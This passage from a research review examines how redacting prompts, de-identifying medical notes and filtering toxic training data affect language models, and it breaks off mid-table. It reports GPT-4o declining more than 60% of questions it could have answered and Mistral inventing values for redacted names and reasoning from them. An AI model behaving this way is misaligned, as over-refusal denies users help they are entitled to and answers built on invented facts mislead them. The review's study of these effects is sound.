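The largest drops come from removing the information the question asked about. Few organisations would delete every date and then ask a model to work out a date. Pal and colleagues left out several tasks that a person couldn't solve after redaction, but they kept the date task and the longer shuffling puzzles. Their worst figures therefore show how much damage careless redaction can do, and a pipeline designed around its task should cause much smaller drops.

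They also relied on a single tagger, which made mistakes. In one puzzle about friends trading books, it labelled the novels *Lolita* and *Frankenstein* as people and turned "the end of the semester" into a date. Yashwant and colleagues call such errors over-redaction and count them as a failure of quality. Taggers can also miss names. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran a detector built partly on spaCy over 500 invented documents, and it missed 12% of people's names and 26% of organisations' names. A more accurate tagger would make fewer mistaken redactions, but it would also remove details that Pal's models could still use.

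Another weakness is that Pal and colleagues left the worked examples unredacted, reasoning that a developer may not have access to redacted data before deploying a system. The prompts therefore gave the models solved problems full of names, followed by a problem full of tags. BART's results on the Quora questions suggest that this mismatch can cause part of the loss. Redacted examples might have shown the larger models how to work with the tags, or when to respond that a question had no answer.

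### Reporting a gap, filling it or working around it

A model given a redacted prompt can reply that information is missing, as Claude and GPT-4o did in an example that Pal and colleagues describe. If the answer depends on the missing detail, this is the best outcome, because the user can supply it or look elsewhere.

The model can also invent values for the redacted text. In the same example, Mistral assigned a sequence of values to the [NAME] tags, reasoned from them and reached the correct answer. Pal and colleagues think this explains why Mistral sometimes scored higher on redacted text, as when its score on putting five objects in order rose from 24.4% to 26.0%. A gain that small could easily be chance, especially as guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o gained more on a test of ambiguous pronouns, from 80.0% to 85.2%, although redaction had changed only about one in seven of the questions.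 Mistral's correct answer still rested on facts that nobody had given it, which is a risk outside a test, where a user may have no answer key to check against.

Redaction software can cause a similar error when it inserts a false value. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared removing a sensitive statement with replacing it with an invented one. Removal did much better when the user wanted a specific task done and the statement concerned health. The researchers explain that the model treated the invented illness as true and based its answer on it.

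Third, the model may answer a different question. Suppose a tenant asks, "I moved into my flat in Glasgow on 3 May. When can my landlord raise the rent?" If the place and date are redacted, the model may explain how rent increases generally work, or assume that the flat is in England. The reply could be fluent, and even accurate for somewhere else, so the tenant may not notice that it doesn't apply to their flat.

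### How well models notice missing information

A reply that something is missing helps only when the situation calls for it. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on this skill in *RefusalBench*. They began with questions that leading models could answer from supplied text, then used language models to introduce a flaw into the question or the text. The flaw was a missing fact, an ambiguity, a contradiction, a false assumption, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that the facts couldn't settle. Some flaws were mild enough that a competent reader would still answer. For the others, the model had to decline and give the right reason.

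Claude 4 Sonnet did best with a single passage, declining for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate at 47.4%. Giving Claude up to 4,096 extra tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Missing facts were among the easiest flaws for models to recognise, which is encouraging for redaction. But models also often chose "information missing" when the real problem was an ambiguity or the wrong level of detail, and overusing that reason raises a model's score on questions where information really is missing. GPT-4o was the clearest case of overcaution, answering only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined but also declining more than 60% of those it should have answered.

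Redacted prompts call for the same judgement. If a user wants help making a complaint to [ORGANISATION] more polite, the model should just edit it. If the user asks when [ORGANISATION] opens, the model should ask for the name. Muhamed and colleagues did not design RefusalBench to test placeholders. Placeholders are easier to notice than facts removed without a mark, so models might spot redacted details more reliably than the missing facts in RefusalBench, or the brackets might make them decline requests they could have handled.

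### Everyday requests

Most everyday prompts don't have one right answer, so Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the answers instead. They selected 384 prompts, each containing five sensitive statements, from a collection of real conversations and prompts with invented personal details added. They removed one statement at a time, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer both versions, and scored the answers with a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is. The scores have no natural unit, so they are useful only for comparison.

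Removing information about the user's relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points when the user wanted a specific task done, but by only 2.07 in personal conversation. Removing health information lowered it by 5.78 points in personal conversation, where that information helps the model respond with sympathy, but made almost no difference to tasks. Removing financial details from simple requests for information raised the score by 0.56, though a gain that small shows little more than that the details weren't needed. A fixed rule such as "always remove health information" would therefore barely affect some answers and make others clearly worse, which supports the people who want to judge by context.

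Two statements can also matter more together than separately. When Liu and colleagues removed a statement about health along with one about interests or beliefs, the score fell 6.05 points more than the two separate drops combined. For example, a user might mention high blood pressure and a new interest in swimming, and each statement helps explain the other. Liu and colleagues argue that without both, the model can't work out the user's motivation. That explanation is close to misread intent, but their score measures the quality of the answer, which can be poor for many other reasons.

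Agyemang and colleagues had a judge model compare answers to original and redacted prompts. It preferred the answer to the original in 78% of 50 comparisons on text full of personal details, and in 80% of 50 on configuration files containing passwords and keys. A judge from a different model family preferred the answer to the original in 75% of 20 comparisons. The redacted prompts used numbered placeholders to keep people distinct, but this didn't remove the disadvantage. Agyemang and colleagues call the loss in quality modest, but a preference rate measures how often an answer was worse, not by how much. The models were also very small, with about three or four billion parameters.

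They also tried rephrasing prompts, using another small model to rewrite identifying details in vaguer terms. This model occasionally invented details or dropped technical facts that the question needed. An automatic check for key terms rejected 7 of 500 rewrites of simple personal text, but 33 of 200 rewrites of text that identified people through circumstances such as their job and whom they had married.

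### When the removed words carried the purpose

None of these experiments directly measures whether a model misjudges what a user wants because software removed part of the prompt. The following three invented cases illustrate how this could happen.

A friend of Dana's writes to a model, "Mark told Dana he would find her if she left. Help Dana word the next message." With unnumbered placeholders, this becomes "[NAME] told [NAME] he would find her if she left. Help [NAME] word the next message." The model can no longer tell whether it is helping the person who received the threat or the person who made it. It might refuse to help a victim, or help write another threat. A toxicity filter that deleted the threat would leave an ordinary request for help with a message, and the model would have no reason to mention the police or a shelter.

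In the second case, a 15-year-old in Leeds writes that she doesn't feel safe alone tonight. If software removes her age and location, the model may still detect that she is in danger, but it can't direct her to a British service for young people. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how models handle mental health crises, recommends that responses take account of the user's location and language, and notes that the right support also depends on age. Stricter software might also remove her statement about her safety as sensitive health information, leaving no sign of a crisis.

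In the third, a man asks, "How do I get into Ruth Cole's email account? She was my mother, she died in March and I'm settling her estate." A tool that removes only names and dates would leave his reason intact, but one that removes whole statements about family and health could reduce the prompt to "How do I get into [NAME]'s email account?", which looks like a request for help with hacking.

A guardrail that reads only the redacted version would have the same difficulty. An organisation could reduce the risk by running the guardrail on its own machines and checking the original text before redacting the prompt and sending it to an outside provider. The model that writes the answer would still receive only the redacted version.

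### What research on personal context adds

Several studies have tested the reverse by giving a model or a judge more information about the user. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the same scenarios with and without the user's background. Including the background raised safety scores by 43.2% across six models. This suggests that removing such details from a prompt could make advice less safe, although the study didn't test redaction software.

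In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had a judge model rate its safety out of 7. For highly vulnerable users, the judge rated the advice 5 (safe) without their profiles and 3 (somewhat unsafe) with them. When the team added one, three or five personal details to the prompts, the rating with profiles rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without profiles. Including a few details in the prompt therefore improved the advice but did not make it safe. The team did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts.

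Real conversations show a similar gap. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model rated each response twice, first with only the recent conversation as context and then with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations first rated safe were rated unsafe for that user once the judge had the profile. Fitness advice changed the most, moving from among the safest kinds to among the riskiest, since exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can harm someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. The judge was not a clinician, so the ratings indicate risk and not actual injury.

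The profiles in that study contained no names or other direct identifiers. Software on the participants' computers had removed names and email addresses before upload, and the researchers excluded identifying information again when they built the profiles. Information about illnesses, habits and circumstances changed the judge's opinion. An organisation could therefore remove many identifiers from health questions without losing the information that matters most for safety, provided it kept the medical facts. Those facts may still help someone identify the user, so this would reduce the conflict between safety and privacy but not end it.

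More context doesn't always help a model read intent. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that personal details can make a model mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one. The man who wants his mother's email password may be lying about her death. Removing his explanation could make a model refuse an honest executor, but it could also stop a thief from using a false story to get help.

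### Hiding the target of an insult

The closest experiment on content moderation used people instead of models. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect moderators from the strain of reading abuse. They asked 80 people to review 100 comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. One group read the originals. A second saw a grey cover over the target of each insult, a third saw softened wording, and a fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the original.

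Hiding the target lowered average accuracy from 79% to 75% and recall for hateful comments from 62% to 54%, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 20 people in each group, and individual recall ranging from 1% to 94% among those who couldn't see the target, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Softening the wording didn't lower recall, which averaged 67%, but participants took an average of 26 minutes instead of 18. All three groups that saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as significantly less severe than the group that read the originals did.

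In interviews, participants explained how a hidden target could mislead them. Calling somebody incompetent may be fair criticism or prejudice, depending on who the target is. Sometimes the covered word was itself a slur, so covering it hid the insult as well as the target. After learning the original wording, some participants wanted to remove comments they had allowed. The group that could reveal the original words had the highest average recall, at 71%, though that difference wasn't significant either.

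## What de-identification takes out of medical records

Hospitals de-identify notes to remove the patient's identity and keep the medical information, but some of that information is lost too. Software deletes some clinical facts by mistake. It also correctly deletes dates and places that help a reader understand the illness, and this loss would remain even if the software made no errors. A third loss may occur later, when developers train a model on the de-identified notes and it learns from text full of placeholders. The evidence is good for the first loss, thinner but convincing for the second, and weak for the third.

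### Clinical facts removed by mistake

*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. The team ran several de-identification tools over two sets of English notes. The first was a sample of 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Placeholders had already replaced the identifiers in these records, so the team filled the gaps with invented names, dates and numbers. The second set was 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists, some scanned or handwritten. A computer scientist and a doctor removed the patients' identifiers by hand, and the team replaced them with invented ones. Because the team had inserted the identifiers, it knew which words a tool should remove.

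Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, correctly removed 5,508 tokens from the letters and wrongly removed 26,544, for a precision of 0.17. The wrong removals were about 18% of the 146,789 tokens that should have stayed. Presidio also missed 1,772 tokens that it should have removed, for a recall of 0.76. Llama 3.3, a general language model that the team had instructed to replace identifiers, did far better, removing 7,214 tokens correctly and 2,404 wrongly, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.99.

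Some earlier studies reported only accuracy, the share of all tokens that a tool handled correctly. Because most words in a letter identify nobody, a tool that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of 0.95 on the letters, higher than Presidio's 0.82.

Presidio's precision was low partly because the team counted removing a doctor's name as a mistake. The law often doesn't require removing those names, but many tools are designed to remove every name they find. In an appendix, the team rescored 100 of the letters, counting the details of doctors and clinics as identifiers. Presidio's precision on those letters was 0.38, so more than three in five of its removals were still wrong. Llama's was 0.63. The team writes that every model improved under the new rule, but this can be true of Llama only if it had scored lower under the original rule on those 100 letters than on the full set.

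Some wrong removals, such as deleting the word "thank", do no harm. To find out how many mattered, a computer scientist and a doctor reviewed 500 wrongly removed tokens from each of three tools on each set of notes. Doctors then rated each loss of clinical information as high severity if it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and low severity otherwise. The last column below gives a rough estimate of clinical losses per note, calculated by multiplying a tool's total wrong removals by the share of clinical losses in the sample, then dividing by the number of notes.

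| Notes | Tool | Clinical losses in 500 mistakes | Rated high | Clinical losses per note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referral letters | Deidentify (adapted) | 22 | 15 | 4 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 14 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 4 |
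| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 13 |

In the letters, Llama's mistakes were the most likely to remove clinical information, but it made so few that a typical letter lost about half as many clinical words as with the other two tools. Most of those tools' mistakes in the letters removed details of doctors and clinics. The results were worse for the discharge summaries, and I would give them more weight because around half or more of each tool's mistakes removed clinical information. The reviewers' examples include changed drug names, missing doses and the loss of "stop" from "stop smoking".

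Hospitals tolerate such errors because they are more afraid of leaving identifying information in. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of notes on children with cancer, treats recall as the main safety measure, on the grounds that an unnecessary removal "only degrades data utility". That priority is sensible for a hospital about to release records, but the data lost in this case includes a patient's dose, and later readers may have no way of knowing that it was there.

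Better tools can prevent most of these mistakes. In a follow-up, *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of BERT, a small language model often used for labelling text, on 1,000 discharge summaries. All three reached 0.99 for both precision and recall on other summaries from the same collection. Llama 3.3 and another large model, which were prompted but not fine-tuned, had nearly the same recall, at 0.97, but a precision of only 0.75 and 0.80. Presidio's precision was 0.61.

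The ordinary BERT model also did almost as well on the referral letters, which it wasn't trained on, so it hadn't just learned one hospital's layout. But the test was easy, because the same software had generated the identifiers in both collections. BERT's recall fell to between 0.75 and 0.83 when the team used names and addresses typical of other languages, though missed identifiers threaten patients' privacy more than they affect the clinical content.

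Hospitals that can't fine-tune a model have a harder time choosing a de-identification tool. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compared nine systems on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group and found that the smaller language models often removed too much text or invented content. Unlike a tool that only masks words, a model that rewrites a whole note can introduce false statements.

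### Counting lost facts automatically

Doctors can't check every deleted word, so researchers have looked for automatic measures. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) used BLEU, a score for how many short runs of words two texts share. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a fairly small open model, on emergency notes from a hospital in Bordeaux. The model's BLEU score stayed above 0.986 out of 1 after the early rounds of training, and the researchers concluded that the text had not changed significantly.

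This is evidence that a fine-tuned model can leave a note almost intact, but BLEU gives every word the same weight, so dropping "no" from "no chest pain" would barely lower the score of a long note. Also, only 935 of the 3,000 test notes contained an identifier. For the rest, the model only had to write "ANONYMOUS".

In 2024, Pissarra and colleagues proposed another measure, based on changes in diagnosis. A model reads the note before and after de-identification and predicts which ICD-10 codes, the international codes for diseases, apply to the patient. The score is the number of codes predicted both times divided by the number predicted at least once. If the model predicts diabetes, asthma and high blood pressure from the original note but only the first two from the de-identified one, the score is two thirds. Removing a name shouldn't change the predicted diagnoses, so a low score suggests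 that the software has removed more than identifying details.

Aghakasiri and colleagues point out that this misses a lot. Suppose a note records that Ruth Cole has lost her job and now lives alone. Her doctor may want to know whether she can afford her insulin and who would find her if she collapsed. If the software deletes that sentence, her medical codes will usually stay the same because she still has diabetes. A test result or a past operation can disappear in the same way.

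Their own measure, CIRE, compares the texts directly. Software aligns the two versions of a note and splits them into passages of 20 tokens. Llama 3 then answers yes or no to whether each altered passage has lost or changed anything clinically meaningful, and the score is the share of passages that haven't. The team tested CIRE against the judgements of people who had labelled 20 notes sentence by sentence. Its correlation with those judgements, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, was 0.78 on the referral letters and 0.40 on the discharge summaries. The diagnosis measure's correlations were −0.34 and 0.04, which makes it useless for this purpose.

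On the full set of letters, CIRE scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the tool. If the measure is right, the tools removed clinical information from 5% to 10% of passages. In the 2026 study, the fine-tuned models scored 0.99 and Presidio scored 0.89. But CIRE makes many mistakes. In one check on discharge summaries that Llama had de-identified, CIRE flagged 72 passages, and people agreed with it on only eight.

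By design, it also ignores the removal of some information. The prompt defines test dates, hospital names and street addresses as not clinical, so software could blank out every admission and test date in a patient's history and still get a perfect score.

### Dates and places that meant something

Ralevski and colleagues tested what happens when such details are removed. Their task was to determine from notes typed by doctors and nurses whether pregnant women at Providence, the US hospital group, had stable housing. Homelessness raises the risk of pregnancy complications, but only 18% of the patients whose notes described unstable housing also had a code for it in the structured part of their records.

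GPT-4 processed 539 notes in their original form and again after de-identification. When the task was only to detect whether a note mentioned housing at all, de-identification lowered recall from 0.781 to 0.704, meaning that GPT-4 missed more mentions. The mentions it did report were about as reliable as before, with precision at 0.936 on the original notes and 0.939 on the de-identified ones.

The study also reports results for a version of the notes that hid the other identifiers but kept the real dates, for patients whose housing was unstable when the note was written. GPT-4's recall was 0.906 on the originals, 0.834 with the real dates kept, and 0.812 when the dates were also shifted or masked. Keeping the dates prevented only about a quarter of the loss. GPT-4 found roughly 202 of the 223 relevant notes in the originals, 186 with real dates, and 181 without. The five-note difference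 between the last two could easily be due to chance, especially since GPT-4 gave slightly different answers each time it ran.

Changed place names probably caused more of the errors. The software had replaced the names of some towns and counties with those of medical facilities and, in one case, a jail. A woman who lived in a town then appeared to live in an institution, and GPT-4 sometimes labelled her housing as unstable or missed the reference to housing. Shifted dates also made some past episodes of homelessness look current. Shifting every date by the same amount would have kept the events in order, so the software may have shifted some dates and missed others.

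The study probably overstates the drop a little. The team picked notes that GPT-4 or one of three other methods had flagged in their original form. They also used GPT-4's answers to find cases that the human readers had missed, and corrected the labels. Both steps favour GPT-4's reading of the originals. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one may handle vague notes better, but no model can tell from a de-identified note that a jail it mentions was a town in the original.

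An invented record shows what date shifting can and can't keep. Suppose Ruth Cole, who lives in Tucson, faints one summer, and the hospital later moves all her dates back by 170 days:

| Event | True date | Shifted date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faints at home | Friday 12 July 2024 | Wednesday 24 January 2024 |
| Starts a new drug for blood pressure | Monday 15 July 2024 | Saturday 27 January 2024 |
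| Returns to the clinic feeling dizzy | Friday 26 July 2024 | Wednesday 7 February 2024 |

After the dates are shifted, Cole still becomes dizzy 11 days after starting the drug, so a model can identify the drug as a possible cause. But if someone faints in Tucson in July, the cause may well be the heat, and nothing in the shifted record would suggest it. Shifting also hides connections to events outside the hospital. The same shift would move a patient's loss of smell from April 2020 to October 2019, before doctors had heard of Covid-19. A researcher studying a heatwave, an epidemic or a contaminated batch of medicine would need the true dates, or at least the true month.

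Blanking out dates loses more information than shifting them all by the same amount, because it also removes the intervals between them. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes Stanford software that shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount and replaces each name with the same surrogate every time. Using a new random name at each visit would break the links between Cole's notes.

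People, like models, rely on the sequence of events in a medical record. *De-Identification of French Unstructured Clinical Notes for Machine Learning Tasks* (2022) reports a trial in which staff assigned diagnosis codes to 64 hospital documents with and without de-identification. The de-identification software had sorted the dates into short, medium and long term and made up new ones to match. The coders said most of their difficulties came from the altered dates and the relationships between them.

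Keeping the intervals between dates reduces privacy. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that staff wrote 91.4% of one hospital's notes on weekdays, a pattern that could help an attacker work out how far the dates had been shifted.

Naming a rare disease in a medical record can reveal who the patient is, because very few people in a region may have it. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses intensive-care notes that have placeholders for rare diseases and their treatments, as well as the usual ones for names and cities. Software that follows this scheme perfectly will remove the most important fact from some patients' records. Race and sex are not on HIPAA's list of identifiers, so a hospital that removes them from notes usually does so for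 fairness rather than to comply with the privacy rule.

### Training a model on placeholders

According to *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, most de-identification software can't replace identifiers with realistic substitutes. Researchers who want a large body of clinical text therefore often have to train on text that contains placeholders. Many use MIMIC-III because it is public. It contains about 11.2 million placeholder tokens, or 6% of its text.

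*Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) describes Clinical BERT, a version of BERT trained further on roughly two million MIMIC notes. It did better than ordinary BERT on three medical tasks. For example, accuracy at judging whether one clinical statement follows from another rose from 77.6% to 80.8%. But scores fell on two tests of finding identifiers in notes, from 93.9 to 91.5 on one and from 92.8 to 92.6 on the other.

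Alsentzer and colleagues attribute the drop in Clinical BERT's scores to the placeholders in its training data. The MIMIC notes it was trained on had standard placeholders where names had been, while the test notes had realistic invented names, so the model had rarely seen clinical sentences like those in the tests. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't train a second model on the same notes with names in them. The drop also nearly disappeared when they started from a version of BERT already trained on biomedical papers. On the first test, the score fell only from 94.8 to 94.7.

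Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, ran the missing comparison between placeholders and surrogates. They made two copies of the MIMIC notes, one with the placeholders left in and the other with them replaced by surrogates, and continued the pretraining of four models on each copy. The models were the base and large versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and of XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on many languages. They then fine-tuned all eight models to find identifiers in a separate set of 1,304 records.

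The models had learned the placeholders. When the researchers blanked out an obstetrician's surname after "Dr.", the large RoBERTa model trained on placeholders predicted an asterisk, which is part of MIMIC's markup, while the one trained on surrogates predicted "Jones". For an admission date, the placeholder model produced a jumble of brackets and digits, and the surrogate model produced a date.

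The choice between surrogates and placeholders hardly affected how well the models found identifiers. The scores here combine precision and recall, averaged over the kinds of identifier. With the large XLM-RoBERTa, surrogates scored 97.99 and placeholders 97.69. With the large RoBERTa, placeholders did better, at 98.40 against 98.20. Surrogates also did better with the smaller XLM-RoBERTa, and the difference between the smaller RoBERTa models wasn't statistically significant. Landes and colleagues had expected surrogates to do better with every model, and they call the large RoBERTa result surprising.

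Poor surrogates may explain some of this. The software drew each date at random from 2010 to 2022, so a discharge date could fall years before the admission date, and it drew ages at random from 1 to 110. The large RoBERTa model trained on surrogates mislabelled ordinary words as hospitals more often than its counterpart did. It also wrongly labelled terms such as Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, and TSH (thyroid-stimulating hormone) as places. But it correctly treated "Gleason" as a scoring system for prostate cancer rather than a person, which its counterpart did not.

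Neither study shows that placeholders make a model worse at medicine. Clinical BERT improved on all the medical tasks despite the placeholders, and Landes and colleagues tested only the search for identifiers. A model trained on placeholders may well write them into a letter it drafts, and it has had less chance to learn how illnesses unfold over real dates. Neither experiment measured the second problem, and the surrogate copy could not have revealed it because its dates were random.

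### Why many tasks hardly suffer

Several studies have found that de-identification costs a model little or nothing. The broadest is by Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022), in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*. They altered the training text for six clinical tasks in various ways, trained BERT models on it, and tested the models on unaltered text. In one condition, a tool replaced every identifier it found with a row of Xs. In another, software masked every number, including numbers written as words. The table gives the change in score, in per cent, compared with training on the unaltered text:

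| Task | Identifiers removed | Numbers removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify a patient's smoking status | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Identify obesity and related conditions | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Judge whether one statement follows from another | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Judge how similar two sentences are | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Find clinical concepts in a note | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Find drugs and details such as dosage | −0.8 | −5.1 |

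Removing identifiers made a statistically significant difference on only one task, where it improved performance. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues suggest that random variation at the start of training, or the loss of irrelevant detail, might explain the gains. Removing numbers substantially hurt performance only when the model had to find doses and strengths, which are numbers.

Cruder methods did far more damage. For example, replacing all the ordinary words with dictionary synonyms lowered the score for comparing sentences by 22%. Those methods change far more than de-identification usually does, so their results are little evidence of what happens when a tool removes only names and dates.

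Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues review earlier studies with similar findings. Obeid and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference between training on original and de-identified notes when models sorted notes into two classes. Berg and colleagues (2020) got similar results on both kinds of text with models that find medical terms, provided that the de-identification tool had moderate to high precision and the researchers chose a suitable way to hide what it found. Vakili and colleagues (2022) either replaced identifiers with pseudonyms or removed every sentence containing an identifier, and neither approach made models worse at finding terms or classifying text. Meystre and colleagues (2014) found that de-identification altered between 1.2% and 3% of the clinical concepts in the notes themselves.

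These results are compatible with the losses at Providence. One reason, as with redacted prompts, is that the tasks rarely need an identifier. A patient's smoking status, for example, doesn't depend on a surname or a town. But a single date may show whether a patient is homeless now or was homeless five years ago, and a single place name may show whether she lives in a house or a hostel. None of the six tasks requires a model to put events in order or work out where somebody lives.

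A second reason is that the models in the 2022 study learned from altered notes but were tested on intact ones. A model can still learn what a prescription looks like if the word "Tucson" is missing from a few hundred training examples, and the next patient's prescription is there in full. GPT-4 had to answer questions about the altered notes themselves. The 2022 study matches the situation of a hospital that trains a model on scrubbed notes and then runs it on its own complete records. A hospital that scrubs each note before sending it to an outside model is in the same situation as the GPT-4 test, and good results from tests on intact notes don't show that its scrubbed notes will still be usable.

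The benchmarks may also have contained little identifying information to remove. Two of the six tasks use "original" sentences from MIMIC-III that had already been de-identified. The small effects on those tasks show that a second round of de-identification does little harm, but not that the first round was harmless.

The quality of the de-identification tool also matters. In the Dutch study, Miranda and colleagues used 102 notes for two tasks, labelling drugs and disorders and deciding whether a drug had caused a disorder. They trained on de-identified notes and tested against the original labels. On the second task, their baseline scored 0.62. The score was 0.59 when a language model had removed the identifiers, and 0.29 when an off-the-shelf NER tool with no training on clinical notes had removed them. On the simpler labelling task, the same NER tool lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.70.

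Decisions about cause suffer more because they need two facts to remain in the notes. If a tool wrongly removes one in five names of drugs and disorders at random, 80% of the names remain, but only 64% of the pairs do (0.8 × 0.8). The sentence containing a remaining pair may also have lost other words it needs to make sense. With so few notes, the exact scores are unreliable. The language model's output even scored higher than the baseline on the labelling task, at 0.97, which is hard to explain except by luck or some quirk of the test. The gap between 0.59 and 0.29 is much larger, though, and those scores compare two ways of removing the same list of identifiers from the same patients' notes.

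## Whether a model must see harmful text to recognise and refuse it

A model trained on little abusive text produces less of it, but is also worse at recognising it in other people's writing. Technical subjects seem to work differently. Developers can keep much of a dangerous subject out of a model with little effect on its other knowledge, and in one experiment a model whose training data left out a whole subject was easier to train to refuse questions about it. Most of the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards.

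The experiments measure recognition (labelling a message as abusive, as a moderation tool must), refusal (declining a harmful request) and how often a model writes abuse itself. A filter can improve one of these while worsening another. Suppose a woman pastes in messages from her former husband and asks whether she should worry. A model that never writes threats is little use to her if it can't tell that "I know what time you finish work" may be one.

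### Early evidence from filtered web pages

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early large experiment in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored each page of C4, a large collection of web pages, with Perspective API, an automatic tool that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They removed every page above a threshold and pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on examples from the tests used to evaluate it, so any remaining difference between models should come from pretraining.

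Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at identifying it. Fine-tuning on labelled examples of abuse didn't make up for what the filtering had removed. The models that identified toxicity best had trained on data from which the researchers removed the least toxic pages.

The filters also affected ordinary question answering, which has nothing to do with toxicity:

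| Pages removed if they scored above | Share of data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the data, and Longpre and colleagues warn that having less to train on may explain the 2.7-point drop. Their other experiments suggest that the amount of data isn't the only factor, since a filter that discarded low-quality pages raised the average by 0.7 points even when it left only 46% of the data. But that filter also improved the quality of what remained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing toxic pages.

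Another explanation is that toxicity filters remove a lot of good writing. Pages with high toxicity scores tended to be much longer than others. In a second collection, the Pile, books contained more profanity and sex than other sources but also ranked among the best for quality. Leaving out the books, about 7% of the Pile, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 points, as much as the strictest toxicity filter had on C4. A filter that works on whole documents may remove an entire novel because one character swears at another.

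### Why a rare concept may be hard to control

Li and colleagues also measured how toxic their models were after post-training and other controls. Their argument depends on entanglement, the overlap between the directions of different concepts. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept *j*

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction, and the dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula ignores the sign because a concept is also entangled with its opposite. If toxicity lies at 60° to anger, the cosine is 0.5, so pushing the model ten units away from toxicity also pushes it five units away from anger.

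Some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more concepts than dimensions. With N concepts in M dimensions, the greatest overlap between any two of them must be at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). For three concepts in a plane, this minimum is √(1/4), or 0.5, which they reach when their lines are evenly spaced at 60°. Uneven spacing can give one concept more room, but it crowds the other two together.

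To see how a model divides limited space among concepts, Li and colleagues trained a tiny model with four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns. Three generators produced four patterns each, and the researchers varied how much of the data came from one of them. They trained the model ten times on each mixture. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43 for this setup, but the usual value was about 0.8. When that one generator supplied little of the data, its patterns were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as its share grew.

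This is a reason to expect filtering to cause problems, since it makes toxic text rare. But a model with four dimensions and 12 patterns is very different from one trained on billions of words, so the researchers also experimented with real text.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, using C4 as the clean text and 4chan posts as the toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture.

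The more 4chan data a model was trained on, the better it classified statements from Toxigen as toxic or not. Toxigen is a collection of harmless and hateful statements about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. To look for the concept of toxicity inside the models, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the output of each attention head, one of the many small components that carry information between words. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one. The difference is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, and a developer would use these heads to control the model.

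The researchers did this with steering, which shifts the output of a model's 30 best heads away from the direction for toxicity while the model writes. They compared steering with a prompt that asks for respectful text and with two kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, while preference training trains it towards the better of two answers. Perspective API then scored the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out abuse.

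| Treatment | Toxigen, clean data | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
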